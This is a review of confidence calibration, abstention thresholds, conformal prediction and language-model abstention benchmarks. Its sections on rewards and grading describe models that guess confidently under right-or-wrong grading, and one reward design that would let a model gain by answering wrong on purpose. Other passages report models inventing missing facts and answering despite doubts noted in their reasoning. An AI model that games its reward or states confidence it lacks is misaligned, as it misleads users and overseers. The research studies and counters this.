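A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this activity contained well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that the models' stated confidence depended on an almost unrelated pattern. The directions in the activity that corresponded to accuracy and stated confidence had a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). Adjusting the activity so that stated confidence matched the internal estimate reduced the calibration error.

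Probes need access to the model's internals and may not transfer to new material. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tested had an average AUROC of 68.7%, and did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers commonly train reasoning models by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by being confidently wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) propose a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward is

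*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. With 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. This is not true of some other penalties. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

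The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They compared RLCR with ordinary training and with other ways of getting a confidence figure from the ordinarily trained model, such as training a separate language model to judge its answers. The table also shows averages over six other question sets.

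| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ordinary training | 50% | 0.37 | 50% | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 72% | 0.36 | 60% | 0.42 |
| Probe | 55% | 0.10 | 53% | 0.38 |
| Separate judging model | 66% | 0.07 | 58% | 0.24 |
| Stated, RLCR | 69% | 0.03 | 68% | 0.21 |

Token probabilities ranked the HotpotQA answers best but were badly calibrated. RLCR was nearly as good at ranking and had by far the lowest ECE, with almost no loss of accuracy (62.1%, against 63.0% for ordinary training). The reward mattered more than the instructions, since just telling the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

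The RLCR model's ECE of 0.21 on the other question sets is still high, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

### Measurements on 2026 models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for an answer and a percentage on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The table shows the four models released in 2026 and a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

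| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Flash-Lite's confidence scored worse than the 0.1875 it would have got by guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% each time. It was badly overconfident on spatial and book questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones, a difference that isn't visible in its overall ECE. The small gaps at the top of the table mean little because the test had only 200 questions and one volunteer.

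A model from later in the year did far worse on a harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (August 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, choosing only those where it put its chance of success at 50% or more, and then try to settle them. They excluded 13, mostly for being already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, the model's average confidence was 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by reporting 50% every time. Some of this overconfidence may come from letting the model choose the problems, since the ones it rates as solvable will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated.

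The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 71.4%, though nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures where its confidence was at least 75%, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore use its confidence to choose which problems to try first, but not to estimate how many it will solve.

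## Setting the threshold for flagging a case

Once a system attaches a confidence to each output, someone has to choose the threshold below which it withholds the answer. The right threshold depends on the harm from errors and the burden of referrals.

Suppose a wrong reading costs the invented hospital 50, mainly because a sick patient waits too long, and a referral costs 5, because a radiologist has to break off and look at the film at once. The units could be pounds or minutes, since only the ratio matters. If the system is right with probability *p*, answering costs (1 − *p*) × 50 on average. Answering is cheaper than referring when

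(1 − *p*) × cost of error < cost of referral

which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − (cost of referral / cost of error)

The hospital's threshold is therefore 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who described it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case is on. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision if the threshold is 0.8. The hospital's confidence scores therefore have to be accurate near 0.9 but can be rough elsewhere.

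If some errors are worse than others, the system should compare the expected penalty for each possible answer with the penalty for referral. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) sets out this method. Suppose the penalty is 200 for missing a collapsed lung, 10 for a false alarm and still 5 for a referral. If the chance of a collapsed lung is *q*, the expected penalty is 200*q* for answering "clear" and 10(1 − *q*) for answering "collapsed". Referral has the lowest expected penalty when *q* is between 2.5% and 50%, so the system should refer a film that it is 90% sure is clear, but answer "collapsed" when it is only 60% sure the lung has collapsed.

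### The X-ray example

Suppose the error cost is again a single value of 50, and the hospital has 10,000 scans in three groups. The system is right on 98% of the first 7,000, 92% of the next 2,000 and 70% of the last 1,000, and its stated confidence matches these figures. Coverage is the share of scans the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
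|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 6.0% | 30,000 |
| Refer the 70% group | 90% | 3.3% | 20,000 |
| Refer the 70% and 92% groups | 70% | 2.0% | 22,000 |
| Refer everything | 0% | – | 50,000 |

If the system answers every case, it makes 140 + 160 + 300 = 600 errors. Referring the last group costs 5,000 and avoids 300 errors that would cost 15,000. Referring the middle group as well would cost another 10,000 but avoid only 8,000 in losses from 160 errors, so under Chow's rule the system answers those cases itself. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve.

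Suppose the system's accuracy on the middle group falls to 80%, perhaps after a change of X-ray machine, while its stated confidence stays at 92%. It now makes 400 errors on those scans. Referring only the last group costs 32,000, while referring both still costs 22,000. Referring both is now the better policy, but the system will keep answering the middle group because 92% is above the threshold. The hospital can discover this only by checking outcomes. In a sample of 100 scans from the middle group, it should expect about 8 errors at the old accuracy and 20 at the new, a difference large enough to notice.

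When the probabilities are wrong, a single threshold may not be the best design. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

### How good the trade-off can get

A perfect ranking would put all 600 errors at the bottom, so the hospital could refer 6% of scans and be right on all the rest. In the example, it refers 10% and still gets 3.3% of its answers wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) attributes this kind of gap to five causes: ambiguous inputs, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a residual category that includes imperfect training and distribution shift.

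Recalibration usually does little to help a system choose which cases to answer. If an adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, the system answers the same cases at a given coverage and makes the same errors. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly when there are several classes, but when Rabanser and Papernot tried it on photographs in 100 categories, it lowered the calibration error and left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles narrowed the gap most, because averaging several models changes the order. Some calibration methods make the selection worse because they give many cases the same score, and the system then chooses among those cases more or less at random.

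A developer can test for a ranking problem by training a second model to predict the first model's errors. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can improve.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A hospital that picks the threshold with the lowest error rate on a test set may have had a lucky sample. Even if the true error rate is 1%, there is a 5% chance that 300 answers will contain no errors. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method that allows for luck. The user chooses a maximum error rate and a small probability δ of exceeding it. The software sorts labelled cases by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle, and calculates the highest true error rate that is plausible given the errors above that threshold. If this rate is under the maximum, the software tries a lower threshold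 so that the system answers more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each attempt is another chance to be lucky, so the software divides δ among all the attempts (13 for 5,000 cases).

On photographs in ten categories, with δ at 0.1% and a 1% error limit, the system answered 78.6% of new images, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong. A 5% limit raised coverage to 96%. These networks are old, but the method works with any model and any confidence score. An unreliable confidence score lowers coverage, since the software has to set a very high threshold to meet the limit.

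#### Conformal prediction

Instead of withholding an answer, a system can return several possible answers and control how often the true one is missing. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For a hospital with 99 labelled films and a 10% error allowance, it works like this:

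1. Set aside the 99 films, which the model must not have trained on.
2. Score each film as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true label. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and find the one at position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 0.75.
4. For a new film, list every label whose score would be 0.75 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 25%.

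If the model gives a new film 60% for a tumour, 30% for an old scar and 10% for normal, the list is "tumour or scar". The hospital can flag every film whose list does not contain exactly one label.

The method works because, if the new film comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the 90th of the original scores, so the true label is on the list. This holds for any model, though a poor one will produce long, useless lists.

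The 90% guarantee applies to the lists as a whole, so single-label answers can be wrong more than 10% of the time. If 60% of films get one label and the other 40% get every label, the long lists always include the correct label, so one in six of the single labels could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The 90% figure is also an average over possible sets of labelled films. With 99 labelled films, the true rate for a particular hospital will typically be within about 3 percentage points of 90%, but it could easily be 85%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 films, which usually keeps the rate between 88% and 92%.

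It is also an average over patients. If 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B, lists that always contain the correct answer for group A and never for group B meet the target. Running the method separately for each group fixes this, provided the hospital knows each patient's group and has enough labelled films from each group.

#### Controlling other kinds of error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the idea to errors of degree, such as the share of a tumour that an outline misses. The user turns a dial λ towards caution, which here means a larger outline, and stops at the first setting where

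[*n* / (*n* + 1)] × average loss on *n* labelled cases + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

for losses between 0 and 1. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, the average loss on those cases has to be 9.1% or less. The extra term allows for the worst possible result on the next case. In tests on images of gut polyps with 1,000 labelled cases and a 10% target, the outlines missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average.

This works only if more caution never increases the loss, and selective risk, the error rate among the answers a system keeps, doesn't meet that condition. Suppose a system gives ten answers and the only wrong one has the highest confidence. Raising the threshold to keep the top five doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) provides a guarantee for such cases that depends on stability, meaning how much the result changes when one labelled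 case is added to or removed from the sample. On ImageNet, with 1,000 labelled images and a target of 90% accuracy, the uncorrected method was just below the target. The estimated correction of 0.6 percentage points raised accuracy to slightly above it.

### What happens when the data change

All these guarantees hold only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. If a new X-ray machine makes films harder to read, the scores for those films will tend to land near the top of the order instead of anywhere in it, and the 90th score is no longer a safe limit. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a conformal target of 90%. Four of them met it on data from the original source. On a small demonstration dataset from a hospital, the lists contained the true answer for only 21 to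 25% of patients. The dataset was meant as a stress test, so a fall this large isn't typical, but the method would not have warned a user about it.

Ordinary confidence thresholds fail for a related reason. In the satellite-image tests in *Beyond Accuracy*, withholding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on the rest when the images were clear. The gain disappeared as the simulated damage got worse, and for the most overconfident encoders, withholding answers reduced accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap between real and ideal performance grew under distribution shift, including on cancer images from a hospital system absent from the training data.

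Missing input can be as hard to detect as damaged input. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about videos and found that its confidence changed only modestly when it received a third as many frames. A system that has missed most of a video should be much less confident, so the software around it needs to count the frames and limit its confidence accordingly.

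*Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews results showing that no method can guarantee accuracy on every input under arbitrary shift, but that a method can guarantee it on a subset if it may abstain on the rest. In a related approach, the system tests a whole batch of new data and rejects all of it if it looks too different from the training data. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) instead assumes that the shift is limited, and uses unlabelled data from the new setting to adjust the conformal threshold. The resulting lists lose less reliability but are longer. Recent work also combines confidence with distance from the training data, which *Explicit Abstention Knobs* credits with better results under shift.

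The hospital already withholds scores until staff have checked 200 films from a new machine, and it can use the same films to set the threshold again.

### When the human is no better

Chow's rule treats a referral as having a known cost, but radiologists make mistakes too. Let *h* be the radiologist's chance of being right about a particular film, *c* the cost of their time and *L* the cost of an error. Referring now costs *c* + (1 − *h*)*L*, so the system should answer when

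*p* > *h* − *c*/*L*

If *c* is 2 and *L* is 50, referral is worthwhile only when the radiologist is more than 4 percentage points more accurate than the system. Suppose a film shows a faint shadow, and the system is 70% likely to be right and the radiologist 72%. The system should answer, though ordering a CT scan would be better. On another film, the system is 92% likely to be right and the radiologist 99%, because an old scar that makes the software less accurate is obvious to a person. The hospital should refer that film, even though the system is much more confident about it than about the first.

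Learning to defer makes this distinction, which a confidence threshold can't, by training the model on cases that record both the human's decision and the true answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "hand over" as one more class the model can choose, with a penalty that depends on whether the expert was right. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, argue for training the model to do well where people do badly, even if this lowers its average accuracy, because people will take the other cases.

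*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also chooses which expert gets the case and what information, such as an extra test, to obtain for them. Its training method can use records where some of that information is missing.

The main obstacle is a lack of data, since few hospitals have several radiologists' independent readings of the same films along with a reliable record of the correct answer. A model trained on one radiologist's habits may also be inaccurate for that radiologist's replacement.

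### Limited reviewers and several warning levels

With a threshold of 0.9, the hospital would refer 10% of its 240 daily films, or 24 on average. By chance alone, it would refer 30 or more on about one day in eight. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum number of cases per expert for each batch, such as a working day, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be too much on a single day. When referrals exceed the limit, the system should send the films where a referral helps most, which are not always the ones with the lowest confidence.

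A fixed limit still ignores how many cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for a referral depend on the length of the queue. If the penalty is 5 when a radiologist is free and 10 when they are busy, the threshold should fall from 0.9 to 0.8 at busy times. The system then answers more doubtful cases when radiologists have less time to check them. If this happens often, it is a reason to hire more radiologists.

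A hospital can also add an option between answering and referring, which is to answer with a printed warning. Suppose the warning adds a loss of 1 in extra reading time and leads someone to catch half the errors. For an error probability *e*, the average loss is 50*e* for a plain answer, 1 + 25*e* for an answer with a warning, and 5 for a referral. The plain answer has the lowest average loss above 96% confidence, the warning between 84% and 96%, and the referral below 84%. In the example with 10,000 scans, putting a warning on the middle group cuts the total loss from 20,000 to 18,000. If accuracy on that group falls to 80%, the total is 24,000 with the warning and 32,000 without it. These figures assume that people read the warnings.

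Chow's rule deals only with ambiguous inputs, so novel inputs still need their own detector. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) treats ambiguity and novelty as separate types of rejection.

### When people disagree about the costs

People can easily make up penalties like those in these examples, but agreeing on them is hard. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of deciding how large the penalty should be for disengaging a car's autopilot. A patients' group might set the penalty for a missed diagnosis at ten times the hospital's figure, which would raise the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99.

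People who disagree about the cost of an error can still agree on which cases to refer. If a referral costs 5, referring only the last group to radiologists is the cheapest policy for any error cost between about 17 and 62.5, so people who put the cost at 30 and at 60 would make the same choice. Between 62.5 and 250 the hospital should refer the middle group too, and above 250 it should refer every case.

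Another way to set the threshold is to fix a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or to fix the coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on the expected loss from answering. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the referral rates instead of assigning weights to errors and referrals. These methods don't require explicit weights, but they still imply a trade-off between errors and referrals. A hospital that lowers coverage from 90% to 70% in the X-ray example makes 2,000 more referrals to avoid 160 errors, or 12.5 referrals per error avoided. Doctors and patients may find that figure easier to argue about than an abstract weight of 50.

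### Unequal effects on groups of patients

Abstaining can raise average accuracy while barely helping some groups, or even harming them. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets where models tend to rely on misleading cues. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

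A confidence threshold can make this worse. Suppose the model is right about 50 of 100 such patients, but has high confidence in only 10 of those answers. It is wrong about the other 50, with high confidence in 30 of them, because it treats the absence of a tube as a sign of health. If the model answers every case, its accuracy is 50%. If it answers only when its confidence is high, it is right in 10 of 40 cases, and its accuracy falls to 25%.

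In Jones and colleagues' tests, average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On one, which involved recognising hair colour, accuracy for the worst group fell. On the chest X-rays and two other datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On a language task, having the model answer only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. The models' accuracy was unequal from the start, and abstaining mostly widened the gap. When the researchers trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstaining, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. That training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, information that hospitals often don't record.

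Later work partly supports this. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves that, for models that predict a number, every group's error falls as coverage falls if the model's features capture everything about group membership that matters to the prediction. A model that relies on chest tubes would probably fail that condition. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstaining reduced errors but, contrary to an earlier claim, did not make outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. The option to abstain can also help, because some fairness criteria are impossible to meet if a classifier has to decide every case, according to a proof cited in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026). But the same paper adds that abstaining on low confidence affects small subgroups disproportionately, and that researchers usually check only broad groups.

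The hospital should therefore calculate coverage and selective risk separately for groups such as bedside patients and people with rare conditions. Equal error rates would not be enough if one group is referred far more often. At this hospital, a referral means a radiologist reviews the case sooner, but in the Thai eye clinics, a rejected photograph meant the patient had to make another trip.

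## Handling ambiguous or unanswerable requests to language models

A language model has more options than a chest X-ray classifier, which can do little except refer the film to someone when it withholds a result. The language model can also ask what the user meant, point out a mistake in the question, or answer the part it can. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the request, and a low confidence score does not identify the problem.

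| Problem | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | My vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much do I give my dog? | Ask for the dog's weight |
| Unclear intent | When did the war end? | Ask which war, or assume the one already under discussion and say so |
| False premise | In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | Explain that he won only one |
| Nonsense | What is the boiling point of our marketing strategy? | Say that the question has no meaning as written, and ask what the user wants to find out |
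| Outdated knowledge | Who is the prime minister of Japan? | Search the web, or give the last known name with its date |
| Nobody knows | Will it rain in Leeds on 3 May 2040? | Decline to predict, and offer how often it rains there in May |

The dog example is adapted from Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, and the war example comes from *Knowing When to Quit* (2026).

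Stating an assumption and answering is often better than asking the user to clarify, because the user gets an answer immediately. It works when the user will notice a wrong assumption and the mistake would do little harm. If a user asks when the war ended, "Assuming you mean the Second World War in Europe, 8 May 1945" wastes only a few seconds if they meant another war. But "Assuming your dog weighs 20 kg, give 100 mg" is dangerous, because a tired owner may read only the number and give a 5 kg dog four times its dose.

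Semantic entropy would not flag the dog question if the model assumed a weight of 20 kg every time.

A bare "I can't answer that" does not help the person asking. Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) argue in *Abstain-R1* that a model should also explain what is missing. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct explanations, and it matched or beat some much larger models on unanswerable questions.

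### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta built AbstentionBench to test whether models withhold a definite answer when they should. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made three more from mathematics and science tests by deleting everything before the final question, so that a problem about a shop's sales might become "How much did she earn?" The 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to catch models that abstain too often.

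The benchmark's categories are similar to those in the table, except that it has no category for nonsense and adds one for subjective questions, whose answers depend on personal views.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. The broad definition covered "I don't know", a caveat, a partial answer or a remark about what made the question unanswerable. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it makes errors equally often in both directions, a model that abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions will appear to do so on about 80%, so small differences between models mean little. The definition also lets a model get full credit for answering "I don't know" to the question about Einstein's second prize, although the user would still believe there was one.

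The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Across the 20 models tested, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical set with missing patient details. Model size made almost no difference, and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

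#### The effect of reasoning training

Reasoning models write out a chain of intermediate steps before answering. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared a version of DeepSeek R1 with Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary model it was built from, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B, the ordinary model behind it. The reasoning models were 24% worse on average at abstaining. They also did worse in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasises.

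The models often invented the missing information. They expressed doubt more often in their reasoning than in their final answers, so they sometimes noted a problem and then answered anyway. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same on one set and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Two pairs of models are limited evidence for a general claim, but a second experiment also supports it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Training on example conversations and human preferences improved abstention in most categories, though not for missing context. The final stage, which rewards answers that software verifies as correct, made abstention worse.

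A system prompt listing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many needless abstentions. A developer can add one in minutes, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it addresses the underlying weakness.

### Results for newer models

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, tested three commercial models from late 2025 on one AbstentionBench dataset per category. The table shows recall.

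| Category | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 100% | 95.7% | 82.6% |
| Unclear intent | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Subjective | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Missing context | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
| False premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Outdated knowledge | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

The samples seem to have been very small, since the three scores for subjective questions match 12, 13 and 14 out of 14. Pan and colleagues' own model had a recall of 92.9% on subjective questions in this comparison but 69.7% in their main test. The last row may also be unfair to newer models, because AbstentionBench labels a question outdated if its answer changed after the models available in 2025 were trained, and a later model may know the new answer.

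The weak results on false premises and missing context are harder to explain away. On the missing-context mathematics problems, all three models were right every time they abstained, so they could probably have abstained more often without making many mistakes. Smaller models can learn to do this. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which is much smaller than those three, with five different methods, and its recall on a larger sample of these problems was between 93% and 98%, though about one in ten of its abstentions was needless.

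TIAR has the model answer each training question eight times and raises the reward for abstaining when most of the attempts are wrong. The adjustment is 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of attempts that are right, excluding abstentions. With one right answer and five wrong ones it is +0.67, and with five right and one wrong it is −0.67. TIAR beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, in a single training run, so the adjustment may add little.

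#### Cautious models and discerning models

A model can score well on unanswerable questions by abstaining on every question. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested for this in October with 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers. Each question had two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong one. Both included the option "I abstain from answering". A model that can tell when the right answer is missing should abstain much more often on the second version.

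| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer missing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abention by about 5 percentage points on average, and the change was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Lack of knowledge only partly explains why the increase was so small. A model that can't identify the right answer can't detect that it is missing, but the published scores imply that Sol chose the right option about 57% of the time when it was available. Even allowing for lucky guesses, Sol seems to have been able to identify over 40% of the answers, yet it nearly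 always picked a wrong option when those answers were removed.

When the right option was present, Astra answered only 37% of the questions, but judging by its scores, it was right on about nine in ten of those. Language models wrote and verified the questions, and no expert checked them, so some of the answers marked "right" may be wrong.

#### Does reasoning still make abstention worse?

In September 2026, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, using six pairs of reasoning and ordinary models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary models were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of the reasoning models. In a parallel experiment, 83 people recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance and took about as long over them as over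 answerable ones. The reasoning models tended to write more when a question had no answer, although they typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning.

The researchers therefore trained four small models to stop sooner. Suppose a model's reasoning has *n* sentences, and sentence *k* is the first to mention that something is missing. The reward is

*R* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*

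A model that identifies the gap in sentence 5 but writes 20 sentences before correctly abstaining receives a reward of 0.63, compared with 0.92 if it stops after sentence 6. Training with this reward improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points.

Rewarding correct responses, without a bonus for brevity, also improved abstention but lowered accuracy by about 2 points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so including them probably explains much of the gain. This suggests that the problem found in 2025 comes from training almost entirely on solvable problems, not from reasoning itself. However, the new models have at most 8 billion parameters, and their training and test questions came from the same benchmarks.

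Two other benchmarks test problems that these experiments mostly leave out. RefusalBench (Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) pairs questions with documents altered to contradict each other or to omit the answer. Among more than 30 models, neither size nor longer reasoning made models better at refusing in the right cases. BullshitBench, which Peter Gostev released in early 2026, consists of confident-sounding questions built on meaningless concepts. Most models accepted the premise of many of them, though Anthropic's recent models usually objected. Other companies' models of similar general ability did much worse, so this skill probably depends on a developer's training choices.

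Developers can now make a model abstain much more often, and models identify questions whose answers are obviously unknowable well. They are still poor at detecting when a question contains a false claim or lacks a necessary fact.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because developers grade them like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a fact correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Developers who choose the version with the highest score will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

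Grading does not create the errors in the first place. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, proves a lower bound on the errors of a model trained only to imitate text:

error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate at telling valid statements from invalid ones) − two correction terms

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a lower bound on a model's error rate that includes two correction terms. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and the other is small when the model is well calibrated in a weak sense. A birthday that never appeared in the training data has 364 wrong answers for each right one, and no pattern that would help a model tell them apart. A model that always names a date will therefore usually be wrong, but the paper notes that it can avoid the error by abstaining.

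The proposed remedy is to subtract *L* points for a wrong answer and to state this penalty in the question. By Chow's rule, applied to exam points, the model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% when *L* is 3.

The *Nature* paper uses 4,326 short factual questions to test how grading affects a developer's choices. Each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two attempts disagreed. This method lowered all four models' scores on ordinary accuracy, but raised their scores when the question stated a penalty of 1 point.

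| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with check | Penalty score, normal | Penalty score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A company that advertises accuracy therefore has a reason not to add the check.

#### Objections to the grading argument

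Stating a penalty for wrong answers may not change a model's behaviour much. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. The four models in the *Nature* test did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four still scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

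This weakens the case for changing the instructions alone, but not for changing what developers optimise. When Mohamadi and colleagues used the penalty as a training reward on difficult mathematics problems, raising it from 0 to 1 cut a small model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while its right answers fell only from about 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but right answers fell to about 63%. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 20 learned to abstain every time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

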